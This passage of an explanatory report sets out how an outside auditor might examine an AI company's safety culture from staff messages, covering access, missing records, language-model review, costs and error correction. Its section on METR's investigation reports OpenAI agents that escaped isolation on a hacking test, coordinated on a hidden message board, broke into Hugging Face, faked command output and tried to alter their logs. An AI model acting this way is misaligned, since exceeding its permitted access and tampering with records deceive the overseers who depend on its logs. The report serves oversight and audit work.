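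Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period, may come closest in practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because how a company handles a model, such as whether it monitors every deployment, can matter as much to safety as the model's own properties. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged such access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access".

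Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow reviews.

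An evaluator with employee-like access could probably read many staff messages. An ordinary employee can usually read open channels and shared documents, but not other people's direct messages or the private channels where executives may settle a dispute. Permission to search messages from a laptop may not include permission to run a model over the whole archive. OpenAI's list of materials for its four assessors does not include staff messages.

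Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that under the voluntary White House accord, the companies still largely decide what their outside auditors or evaluators see. The accord gives nobody a right to staff messages. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements with the four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord, so at least one signatory evidently believes it can comply without sharing staff messages.

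### METR's six days at OpenAI

The closest precedent for the practical side of the audit is an investigation involving messages written by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found one another and set up an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, trying to reconstruct the events.

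OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions beforehand, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had investigated it. An audit of safety culture would need to cover those things, since they concern choices that people made. As MINT notes, OpenAI itself reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run and that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced", but METR's inquiry did not cover this. Apollo has proposed process reviews to fill this kind of gap. For each change during a training run, reviewers would see what warning signs the developers had and how they responded.

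METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. It eventually received about 1.2 million entries from the message board (more than 70,000 distinct messages and files) and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The investigators, who also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

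Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched every transcript, in segments, for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries along with random samples and wrote summaries, and the investigators checked selected passages themselves. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR admits that it had to defer to them substantially and that some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

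One sweep searched for agents that tried to warn a person about what was happening. It found three to six that briefly considered doing so, but none that did. An auditor may therefore find concerns in an agent's reasoning that never reached an employee, and should record them separately from concerns that people raised.

The investigators also discovered that their first data were badly incomplete. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

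For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the relevant test and dates that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to a likely author. It could not trace the remaining one. METR concluded that it now had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these covered only a bit over 90% of the activity itself because many had sections missing.

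Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked the first set to mislead. A search for known signs of misconduct tends to find misconduct that people already know about. METR discovered the problem because it could check the transcripts against a second record, the message board. An auditor of staff messages should likewise insist on a simple, stated rule for selecting records, and have an independent record to compare them with.

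The investigation was limited because it was brief and depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR has said that a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected judgment calls in drafting the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes. If companies won't volunteer that access after severe incidents, the commenter wanted legislation to compel it.

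### How records go missing

Most gaps have ordinary causes. Many companies set their chat systems to delete messages after a fixed period, to save storage or to limit what a future lawsuit can uncover. In March 2023 a federal judge found that Google, a leading AI developer, had failed to preserve employees' chats for a lawsuit by the games company Epic. Google's system deleted many chats after 24 hours unless employees turned history on, which the company left up to them. People who expect trouble can use such a setting to avoid leaving a record. An auditor should ask for the deletion settings and every change to them. If the company shortened the period just before an audit, it should explain why.

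An auditor may not receive private channels and direct messages even if the company has kept them all. Chat services commonly make it easier for a company to export its public channels than its private ones, so an export labelled "all messages" may contain only what every employee could read. The missing messages matter because people who hesitate to object in front of 500 colleagues may object in a group of four.

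Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. Anthropic may ask METR to remove privileged material from its publications, UA.News reports. Companies often bring in lawyers after a serious incident, when the auditor most wants to know who knew what. A company can stretch the protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into routine business emails to make the emails look privileged. Google denied this. Litigants in American courts usually have to list the documents they withhold as privileged, with the date, the people involved and the reason for each. An auditor could ask for a similar list, and for an independent lawyer to check a random sample of it.

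A company may withhold records deliberately, but a helpful employee can also leave some out by sending only what she thinks is relevant. She may omit a thread about a cancelled test because the model never shipped, not knowing that the auditor is counting cancelled tests. The auditor should therefore take the company's records unfiltered and apply the codebook itself.

Messages that staff send on personal phones are the hardest to recover, because the company never held them. The best evidence that staff commonly use personal phones for work messages comes from finance. In September 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms. Between 2018 and 2021, their employees, including supervisors and senior executives, had routinely discussed business in text messages on personal devices, and the firms had failed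 to keep most of those messages. The SEC eventually charged more than 100 firms, with penalties totaling over $2 billion.

These firms had a legal duty to preserve business messages and compliance departments to enforce it. AI companies generally have no comparable duty for staff chats, so their employees face fewer barriers to using personal apps. But we can't tell from the penalties what share of messages went unrecorded, and traders may have had stronger reasons than engineers to avoid the official channel. To investigate, the firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of staff. An AI auditor is unlikely to get such messages without the employees' consent, but it can ask employees in confidence which apps they use for work.

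Agent logs can go missing in ways that staff messages don't. METR found transcripts that broke off early and others that lost sections when the agent's computing environment reset. It also estimates that agents faked command output in over 7% of the transcripts. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents also tried to edit their logs afterwards but apparently failed, because a separate mechanism had recorded the transcripts that METR read. An auditor should therefore ask for logs from a system that the agents cannot write to.

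### Checking for gaps

The easiest check is to look for gaps in numbering. Ticket systems and code-review tools commonly number items in order, so if an export contains tickets 4,410 and 4,412, the company should be able to account for 4,411. There may be an innocent explanation, such as somebody deleting a duplicate. Many chat systems timestamp messages instead of numbering them consecutively. For these, the auditor can look for replies to missing messages or weeks when a busy channel falls silent, and can compare daily totals with the chat service's usage statistics. None of these checks can detect conversations on another system.

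Calendars and code history can reveal some missing records. A meeting called "launch decision" with eight people in it should normally leave notes, a transcript or follow-up messages. If nine such meetings left something and the tenth left nothing, the auditor can ask the people who attended the tenth. Code history is useful because it is hard to alter unnoticed. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to software, gives each change a fingerprint that depends on all the changes before it. Removing an old entry alters every later fingerprint, so the history no longer matches the copies on other people's machines. If the history shows that someone switched off a safety filter on 3 May, the auditor can look for the discussion that led to it.

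The auditor should also draw records at random, as METR did. After the company delivers its export, the auditor picks employees, channels and dates with a random number generator, then watches an administrator retrieve those messages from the live system. If a message is in the live system but not in the export, a person or a faulty filter removed it. This check works only if the company couldn't predict the draw, and it can't detect records missing from both the export and the live system.

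To find out about missing records, the auditor needs employees who can report in confidence, for example that a team argued about a launch on Signal or that a manager asked everyone to delete a thread. Employees will do so only if they feel safe. Whistleblower obligations could help, and in Illinois these take effect in January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AI companies and evaluators are also discussing a measure that would have company employees observe the evaluators' embedded teams at work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measure is meant to prevent leaks of trade secrets, but employees would be unlikely to report something awkward in front of an observer from their company.

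The auditor can also use these sources to calculate how much could be missing. Suppose it uses interviews and outside researchers' copies of their correspondence with the company to list 300 disagreements about safety tests, without consulting the export. It then finds all 300 in the export. If the true share of missing events is p, the chance of finding them all is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 1%. If one of the 300 events were absent, the bound would rise to about 1.6%. When no events are absent, dividing 3 by the number of events gives nearly the same bound, so 100 events would give about 3%. In METR's final sample, one message in 100 had no identifiable author. The same method gives a bound of about 4.7% for that sample, which is consistent with METR's estimate that it had the agents behind well over 95% of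 the activity.

The 1% figure assumes that the 300 events are like a random sample of all events of that kind, and that each could go missing independently of the others. Either assumption could be wrong. The sample may not be representative, because people may be less likely to delete records of events that also left a copy outside the company. And if all 300 events come from ten launches, and the company tends to keep or lose each launch's records together, the auditor has in effect checked only ten independent cases, which raises the upper bound to about 26%. The bound also covers only the kind of event on the list. An auditor who finds every disagreement about tests learns little about whether records of retaliation are missing, and people have more reason to hide those.

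If some records may still be missing, the auditor can calculate how much they could change the result. In the example at the start of this section, the export contained 150 concerns, of which managers had answered 100, or 67%. If the checks suggest that another 50 may be missing, the true response rate is between 50%, if managers answered none of those, and 75%, if they answered them all. The auditor should publish that range instead of the 67%.

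## Reading the records with a language model

Once the auditor has the records, it must reduce about 20 million messages to a list of threads short enough for people to check. The result depends as much on how the auditor prepares the records as on the model. For example, neither a person nor a model can tell from the message "fine, ship it" alone whether the sender is overriding a safety objection or approving a routine design change.

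### From raw messages to flagged threads

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for reading an AI company's messages with a language model. A reasonable one would have eight steps, several of which lawyers or researchers already use on other kinds of text.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild threads | 20 million messages with sender, time, channel and any reply links | About 2 million threads |
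| Remove duplicates | Threads, including quoted and forwarded copies | One copy of each text, with a list of everywhere it went |
| Replace names with codes | Names, email addresses and nicknames | Codes that keep each person's role, such as "P0417, safety tester" |
| Label | One thread and the codebook | One or more categories, "none", or "needs more context" |
| Extract evidence | A labelled thread | The exact words behind each label, with message numbers |
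| Group similar threads | All threads that raise a concern | One group for each underlying problem |
| Link to decisions | A group of concerns, with tickets, approvals and code changes | A dated sequence of events |
| Pass to people | A flagged thread, its evidence and the sequence | A verdict of confirmed, rejected or unresolved |

Rebuilding threads is hard because chat services generally record which message a reply belongs to only if the sender used the reply button, and many people type the next message into the channel instead. The auditor therefore needs a rule, such as treating messages less than half an hour apart in the same channel as one conversation. Suppose a tester writes at 10:00 that a filter misses a fifth of the biology requests in Portuguese, and her manager answers at 14:00. The half-hour rule puts his answer in a different thread, and the audit will wrongly record "no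 written answer found". A looser rule might attach an unrelated reply to her report, such as "on it" about a broken printer. A model could do better by judging whether each message answers an earlier one, and the auditor can test it on a few hundred conversations that people have pieced together by hand. Emoji reactions belong in the thread too, because a vice-president's thumbs-up may be the only record of approval.

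Duplicates come mostly from email, where a reply usually quotes everything before it. The first message in a chain of ten can appear ten times, so an auditor who didn't remove the copies could count one worried email as ten concerns. Software can find exact copies by comparing fingerprints of the text, and near-copies by counting the runs of words that two texts share. The auditor should still keep a list of where each copy went. If someone forwarded a tester's warning to the chief executive, the forwarded copy shows that the chief executive was sent the warning, even though it isn't a new concern.

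Replacing names with codes makes it harder for a reader to recognise people, though a colleague could often work out who P0417 is from the project and the date. The codes have to preserve each person's role, because under the codebook a reply counts as a substantive answer only if it comes from someone able to act. Each person also needs the same code in chat, email and tickets so that the auditor can follow the tester's complaint from one system to another.

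The reading model then receives one thread with the codebook and returns a short record, such as "concern raised, message 1; substantive answer, message 4". It also needs an option to return when the thread doesn't contain enough information. *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes such an option in a system that extracts statements about company culture from stock analysts' reports. The software fetched related passages from the same report only when the model replied "I need more context", so that irrelevant text would not bias the first reading.

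Li and colleagues also told the model to justify each cause or effect it reported by citing words or reasoning from the text, and allowed it to answer "N/A". An auditor can be stricter and require word-for-word quotations, which a simple program can then check against the thread. This catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that were meant as jokes.

Grouping related records keeps an auditor from counting one flaw as many. If 37 people complain about the Portuguese filter in 37 threads, the auditor should report 37 threads and one underlying problem. Software can convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then group the texts whose embeddings are close together. People still have to inspect the groups. Li and colleagues used this method to sort the causes and effects their model had extracted into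 50 clusters, then reviewed the clusters by hand and settled on 18 kinds of cause and 17 kinds of effect.

To link a concern to later decisions, the model looks for tickets, approvals and code changes that mention the same system or people. For the filter, it might propose that the tester reported the flaw on 4 March, someone opened a ticket on the 5th, an engineer closed it as "won't fix" on the 9th, and a director approved the release on the 11th. These dates don't show that the director knew about the ticket, so a person has to find that out, probably by asking.

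The people who check the flags should see each thread and the messages around it. They should also receive some threads the model did not flag, without knowing which ones they are. If they saw only flagged threads, they might start to agree with the model out of habit, and nobody would learn what it had missed.

### Labelling everything, searching first, or sending an agent

The auditor can have the model label every thread. Only this design directly gives the rates an audit of culture needs. The response rate, for example, depends on concerns that managers handled well, which someone searching for misconduct would not look for.

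This method can miss problems because the model reads each thread alone. For example, a manager might write "go with B for the 14th", when only a planning document shows that option B skips the second round of misuse testing. In a worse case, three engineers might mention in three separate threads that they assume somebody else ran a test. Each message seems harmless by itself, and only a reader who compares them will notice that nobody ran the test. The auditor can reduce the problem by giving the model a glossary of project names and the messages just before and after each thread, but can't include all of the company's records with every thread.

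Searching first costs much less, because the expensive model reads only the hits. Li and colleagues began with 2,451,766 analyst reports. They searched for phrases such as "corporate culture", trained a smaller model to find similar passages, and had a generative model (one that writes text, as the reading model does) discard those that weren't about culture. That left 138,545 passages from 86,112 reports (about 3.5% of the total).

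Keyword search works well for analysts' writing, because analysts often use the word "culture" when they discuss it. An engineer who is alarmed about a launch may write only "are we really doing this?", which contains nothing an auditor would think to search for. The auditor won't notice the omission, because nobody reads the threads that the search missed. Li and colleagues compared their model's answers with human labels on 200 passages, but these all came from the search results, so the comparison couldn't show how many relevant passages the search had missed. The first set of transcripts that METR received from OpenAI was incomplete for the same reason.

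Searching first is still useful for finding a specific event, such as a test the company cancelled in March, and it may be unavoidable for agent logs. If 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would contain 2.6 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the hypothetical company's staff write in a year. A company that runs agents all day would produce far more.

The auditor could also give an AI agent a question and let it follow leads across documents. This is the closest of the three designs to what a human investigator does. Starting from the tester's complaint, the agent might open the ticket, read the transcript of the meeting where the team discussed it, and then check whether anyone changed the filter. It could find out what option B was, and it might notice that nobody ran the three engineers' test.

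An agent misses whatever is in the records it doesn't open. Its findings can't show how common a problem is, because it chooses what to read, and a second run may open different records and reach a different conclusion. It may also settle on an explanation early and then look mainly for documents that fit. An agent's investigation is much harder for another auditor to check than a labelling pass, which can be repeated with the same codebook and compared thread by thread.

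It makes sense to combine these methods. The model would label every staff thread, which gives the rates. Agents would investigate the serious concerns that have no written answer, and a random sample of the answered ones to check whether the answers led to any action. Searches would cover the agent logs and any event that an interviewee mentions.

### What one pass costs

Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the mid-priced model, which was released on 28 September 2026. If each of the 2 million threads has 500 tokens and the model returns a 50-token label for each, labeling them all would cost $2,000 for a billion input tokens and $1,000 for 100 million output tokens. The total would be $3,000, compared with about $1.7 million for people to read the same threads once. Anthropic charges half price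 for work submitted in batches, which would reduce the total to $1,500.

An actual pass over the records would cost more, because the model needs more than the thread alone. The table adds the cost of three likely extras at full price.

| Item | Tokens per thread | Cost for 2 million threads |
|---|---|---|
| The thread and a short label | 500 in, 50 out | $3,000 |
| A codebook, sent with every thread | 3,000 in | $600 |
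| Neighbouring messages for context | 2,000 in | $8,000 |
| Written reasoning before each label | 500 out | $10,000 |
| Total | 5,500 in, 550 out | $21,600 |

The codebook is cheap because the provider can store text shared by many requests and charge less to reuse it. In October Anthropic cut the price of reusing stored text with this model from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. Without storage, the codebook would add $12,000. Reasoning is on by default in Sonnet 5.5, so an auditor who budgets only for the 50-token label may underestimate the cost.

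A smaller model would cost less still. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At those prices, the whole pass in the table would cost about $1,650, even without stored text. Willison also found that the same long prompt takes about 1.25 times as many tokens on this model as on the previous Haiku, so estimates based on older projects will be too low. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic recommends the model for classification and other high-volume work. An auditor could have it read everything and send the doubtful threads to a larger model, but the larger model would never see a thread the smaller one wrongly dismissed.

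Agents cost much more per question. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to investigate one concern, and at each step it reads 50,000 tokens of accumulated material and writes 500. That comes to 2 million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, or $4.20 at Sonnet 5.5's list price. Investigating 2,000 serious concerns would cost $8,400, which is affordable, but investigating all 2 million threads would cost $8.4 million. The number of steps is also hard to predict. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that Sonnet 5 cost more per benchmark task than Opus 4.8 ($2.29 against about $1.97), despite its lower list price, because it used so many tokens. An auditor should therefore try a few dozen cases before setting a budget.

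Having people check the flagged threads would cost more than any of these passes over the staff messages. If the model flags 2% of threads, checking all 40,000 at five minutes each would take about 3,300 hours and cost $167,000 at $50 an hour. Moving from the $3,000 pass to the $21,600 one would therefore pay for itself if the extra context and reasoning removed about 4,500 false alarms. These figures exclude the cost of engineers to prepare the data and any special hardware the auditor may need if the records can't leave the company.

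### Finding relevant documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have the longest experience of using software to sort other people's messages. In American lawsuits, each side usually has to hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, which may be scattered among millions of emails. Lawyers call using software to find these documents "technology-assisted review". In its older form, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and a machine-learning program learns from those labels and ranks the rest by likely relevance. The lawyers then read down the ranking until relevant documents become rare.

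*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the older methods already worked fairly well on email. It cites tests from 2009 on 569,034 emails, of which between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant to each topic. In the least precise result, 67.3% of the emails selected were relevant, and the method found 86.5% of all the relevant emails. In the most precise result, 88.4% of the emails selected were relevant, and the method found 69.2% of all the relevant emails. Auditors call the share of relevant items found sensitivity, and lawyers call it recall. Even the rarest topic was 30 times as common as the overruled objections in the hypothetical company, which make up 200 of its 2 million threads.

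Language models are newer to this work. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two tools made by the software company Relativity, based on 45,004 documents from the American opioid lawsuits. The language model tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents, while the older machine-learning tool, used together with junior lawyers, found 64.4%. However, only 28.6% of the documents the language model selected were relevant, compared with 39.2% for the older tool and the lawyers.

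Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and argue that the comparison was unfair. In the older process, a document counted only if the software put it forward and a junior lawyer agreed that it was relevant. Nobody filtered the language model's selections this way. When the same lawyers filter both, the older tool finds 64% of the relevant documents and the language model finds 59.5%. With no filtering, the figures are 97.2% and 88%. However, the older tool had put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three quarters of the collection, so its 97.2% is less impressive than it sounds.

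A simpler program did about as well as the language model. It learned from 2,000 documents that the junior lawyers had labelled, and it ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware after less than an hour of preparation. Cormack and Grossman invented the method behind this program, so they have an interest in the result, but they used the law firm's data and an open-source implementation. An auditor should probably try a simple program like this before assuming that a language model is necessary. It might do well at finding threads about safety, because their vocabulary is distinctive. It is less clear whether it could tell a substantive answer from "great catch, thanks", because that depends on how one message relates to another, and the opioid test didn't require such a judgement.

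The people in the test often disagreed. Of the documents that either the senior expert or the junior lawyers marked as relevant, both marked only 32%. The language model, on its stricter setting, had a 42% overlap with the expert, which was higher than the junior lawyers' overlap. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, professional reviewers overlapped with each other by 16% to 35%, and one archivist who reviewed the same documents twice overlapped with himself by 60% to 81%. An error rate measured against one person's labels therefore depends partly on how that person happened to judge the documents.

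Several things limit what an auditor can learn from this test. The expert found only 73 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000, so the language model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 94%. The firm has also kept its prompts confidential. The language model may have been trained on years of press coverage of the opioid cases, but an AI company's unannounced launch would have no such coverage. Most importantly, the task was to find documents relevant to a dispute, which a tool could do perfectly without measuring the company's culture.

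### Measuring culture from what people write

Researchers have measured culture from internal messages without using a language model. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) analysed 10.24 million emails that 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology firm exchanged over five years. They wanted to know how well each person fitted in and how that changed from month to month.

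Their software sorted the words in each email into 64 categories of style and meaning, such as pronouns, negations and swearing. For each employee and month, it calculated the share of words in each category, separately for the emails she sent and those she received. It then compared the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Cultural fit is the negative logarithm of this divergence, so it rises as a person's writing becomes more like that of the people who write to her. The researchers used these categories rather than technical vocabulary because two people solving the same customer's problem will use the same jargon whether or not they get on.

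The measure predicted promotions and departures well. Employees with high cultural fit had a 48% chance of promotion to manager by the end of their third year, 1.5 times that of employees with median fit and 2.7 times that of employees with low fit. Those with low fit had a 46% chance of being forced out over the same period, four times that of employees with median fit. Among employees who had settled in, a fall in fit tended to come before a voluntary departure.

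This is evidence that internal messages carry information about culture that a survey might miss. But Srivastava and colleagues measured whether people match their coworkers, not what those coworkers value. At a company where everyone dismisses safety warnings, an engineer who also dismisses them would score well, and one who keeps objecting might score badly. An auditor could check whether people who raise serious concerns score lower on cultural fit afterwards, which might be an early sign that they are being excluded, but nobody appears to have tested this.

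*Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2021) used 209,480 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, to score companies on five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. A program that learns which words occur in similar contexts helped the researchers build a dictionary for these values. They then scored companies in each year from 2001 to 2018, producing 62,664 scores for each value. The scores correlated with business outcomes, including risk-taking and the manipulation of reported earnings. But executives choose their words carefully on these calls, and a company whose managers often talk about integrity may not have more of it. The method is mainly of historical interest to an auditor, because it scores vocabulary and can't show whether anyone answered a warning.

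The later study of analysts' reports used a generative model and could extract more, including what analysts thought had caused a culture and what it led to. On the 200 passages that people had labelled, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the right type of culture in 98.5% of cases. It scored only 84% on causes, and comparable models from Anthropic and Google scored 71.5% and 75.5%. Today's models are considerably stronger, but the lower accuracy on causes is still relevant to an audit, because linking a concern to a later decision is also a judgement about causes.

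Li and colleagues also applied the method to earnings calls and employees' online reviews. Executives and analysts mostly attributed changes in culture to business strategy, while employees attributed them to the management team. All three sources contain opinions about culture meant for outsiders, but the difference suggests that an auditor who reads mainly executives' email will get a different picture from one who reads engineers' chats, so auditors should report results by rank.

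In the closest recent test on workplace chat, *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) had seven language models estimate the expertise of 43 Slack users from 27,188 messages. They compared the estimates with 27 of the users' own ratings of their skills. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average error of about 21%, and more messages from a person improved the estimates only slightly. This result is a reason to be wary of asking a model how much a particular manager cares about safety, although the self-ratings may also have been wrong and expertise is different from culture. It is safer to ask whether the manager answered a particular warning, because a person can check that against the thread.

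### Summarising conversations in clusters

Anthropic has a system called Clio that reads people's conversations with its AI assistant, Claude, and reports what they use it for. Clio is the nearest thing to a language model working through a huge private archive and showing people only summaries, though it doesn't measure culture or relevance to a dispute. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about attacks on Clio, describes how it works. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and deletes small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A model summarises each remaining cluster, and another check grades how well the summary protects privacy, from 1 to 5.

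An auditor could use the same approach for a first look at the archive. It would show which safety topics staff discuss most, in their own words, before anyone had settled the codebook, and nobody would need to read individual messages. The privacy protection is imperfect, and *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that personal information could survive several stages if the safeguards fail together.

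Deleting small clusters would be a serious mistake in the main audit. A dispute over one launch may fill six threads among four people, and the system would remove it because so few people took part. Even if the software grouped all 200 overruled objections into one cluster, the auditor would get only a one-sentence summary that managers sometimes override testers, with no dates, launches or quotations to check. An audit of safety culture should therefore keep its rarest threads and pass them to a few people with permission to read them.

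## Measuring and correcting the model's errors

The auditor measures how often the reading model is wrong by comparing its labels with those that trained people give to a reference sample of threads. Sensitivity is the share of threads truly in a category that the model flags, and specificity is the share of threads outside the category that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged threads that belong to the category. Prevalence is the share of all threads that truly belong to the category. The auditor usually wants to report prevalence because it describes the company's records rather than the model.

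### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 4,000 of the hypothetical company's 2 million threads (0.2%) contain a real safety concern, and that the model has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Real concern | No concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,600 | 19,960 | 23,560 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 1,976,040 | 1,976,440 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,996,000 | 2,000,000 |

Only 3,600 of the 23,560 flags are correct, so precision is about 15%. The model wrongly flags just 1% of the threads without a concern, but those threads outnumber the ones with a concern by 499 to 1. Accuracy alone would hide this problem, because the model labels 99% of threads correctly. A program that never flagged anything would label 99.8% correctly.

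False alarms also distort the response rate. Suppose managers answered half of the 3,600 real concerns that the model flagged. Most of the false alarms are routine questions, and 90% of those got a proper answer. An auditor who calculated the rate from all the flags would report 84%, when the true rate for the real concerns is 50%.

Having people check every flag, at the same speed and pay as before, would cost roughly $98,000. This would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find the 400 missed concerns. The cost would also recur for every category, company and year. An auditor who only needs a rate can have people read far fewer threads and correct the model's count statistically.

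### Correcting the count with known error rates

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They often use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade text. It starts from the fact that flags come from two sources, real cases that the model caught and other threads that it flagged by mistake:

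flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the model flags 1.178% of threads, so the estimate is (0.01178 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00178 / 0.89 = 0.2%. This is the right answer, but only because we used the exact error rates. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the auditor assumes a specificity of 99% and the true value is slightly different.

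| Real specificity | Share of threads flagged | Corrected estimate, assuming 99% | Implied number of concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1.278% | 0.31% | About 6,200 |
| 99.0% | 1.178% | 0.20% | 4,000 |
| 99.1% | 1.078% | 0.09% | About 1,800 |
| 99.2% | 0.978% | Below zero | None |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity changes the estimate by more than half. A much larger error in sensitivity matters less. If the model catches 80% of concerns but the auditor assumes 90%, the estimate falls only to 0.18%.

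Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 threads that humans have labelled as containing no concern. Reference sets are often far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell which of 164 pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The paper sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model flags less than 3.2% of pairs. That may be acceptable when similar pairs are common, but the formula would be nearly useless for something that happens in one thread in 500.

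Pinterest has faced the same problem in production when estimating the daily share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method. When the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. The team's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is 1% and the measured prevalence is 1.18%, so the auditor would always have to apply the correction. Before accepting that a sudden rise is real, the Pinterest team has the model label the same posts again and sends the most influential ones to experts. This would be a sensible precaution for an auditor who sees concerns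 jump from one month to the next.

The formula doesn't work if the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked conversations handled by AI agents in a live transaction service. It caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that were present. In one batch it raised no flags, so there was no count to correct, and the batch could have contained any number of problems. The paper also warns against measuring sensitivity in one unit and applying it to another. If 37 threads contain complaints about one faulty filter and the model flags one of those threads, it has found the problem but caught only 3% of the threads. To correct a count of threads, an auditor therefore has to measure sensitivity by thread.

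Comparisons between companies are riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a common measure of a test's quality, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on this measure when it graded one AI model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. Using the same error rates for both AI models reversed the comparison in that subject, making the more accurate model appear worse with high apparent confidence.

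The reading model in the worked example has a good score of 0.89, but reusing its error rates from one company at another could still mislead. If its specificity is 99% at the first company and 98.9% at the second, where staff write differently, the second will seem to have 56% more concerns even if the true rates are equal. Each company therefore needs its own reference sample.

### Correcting the count with a random sample

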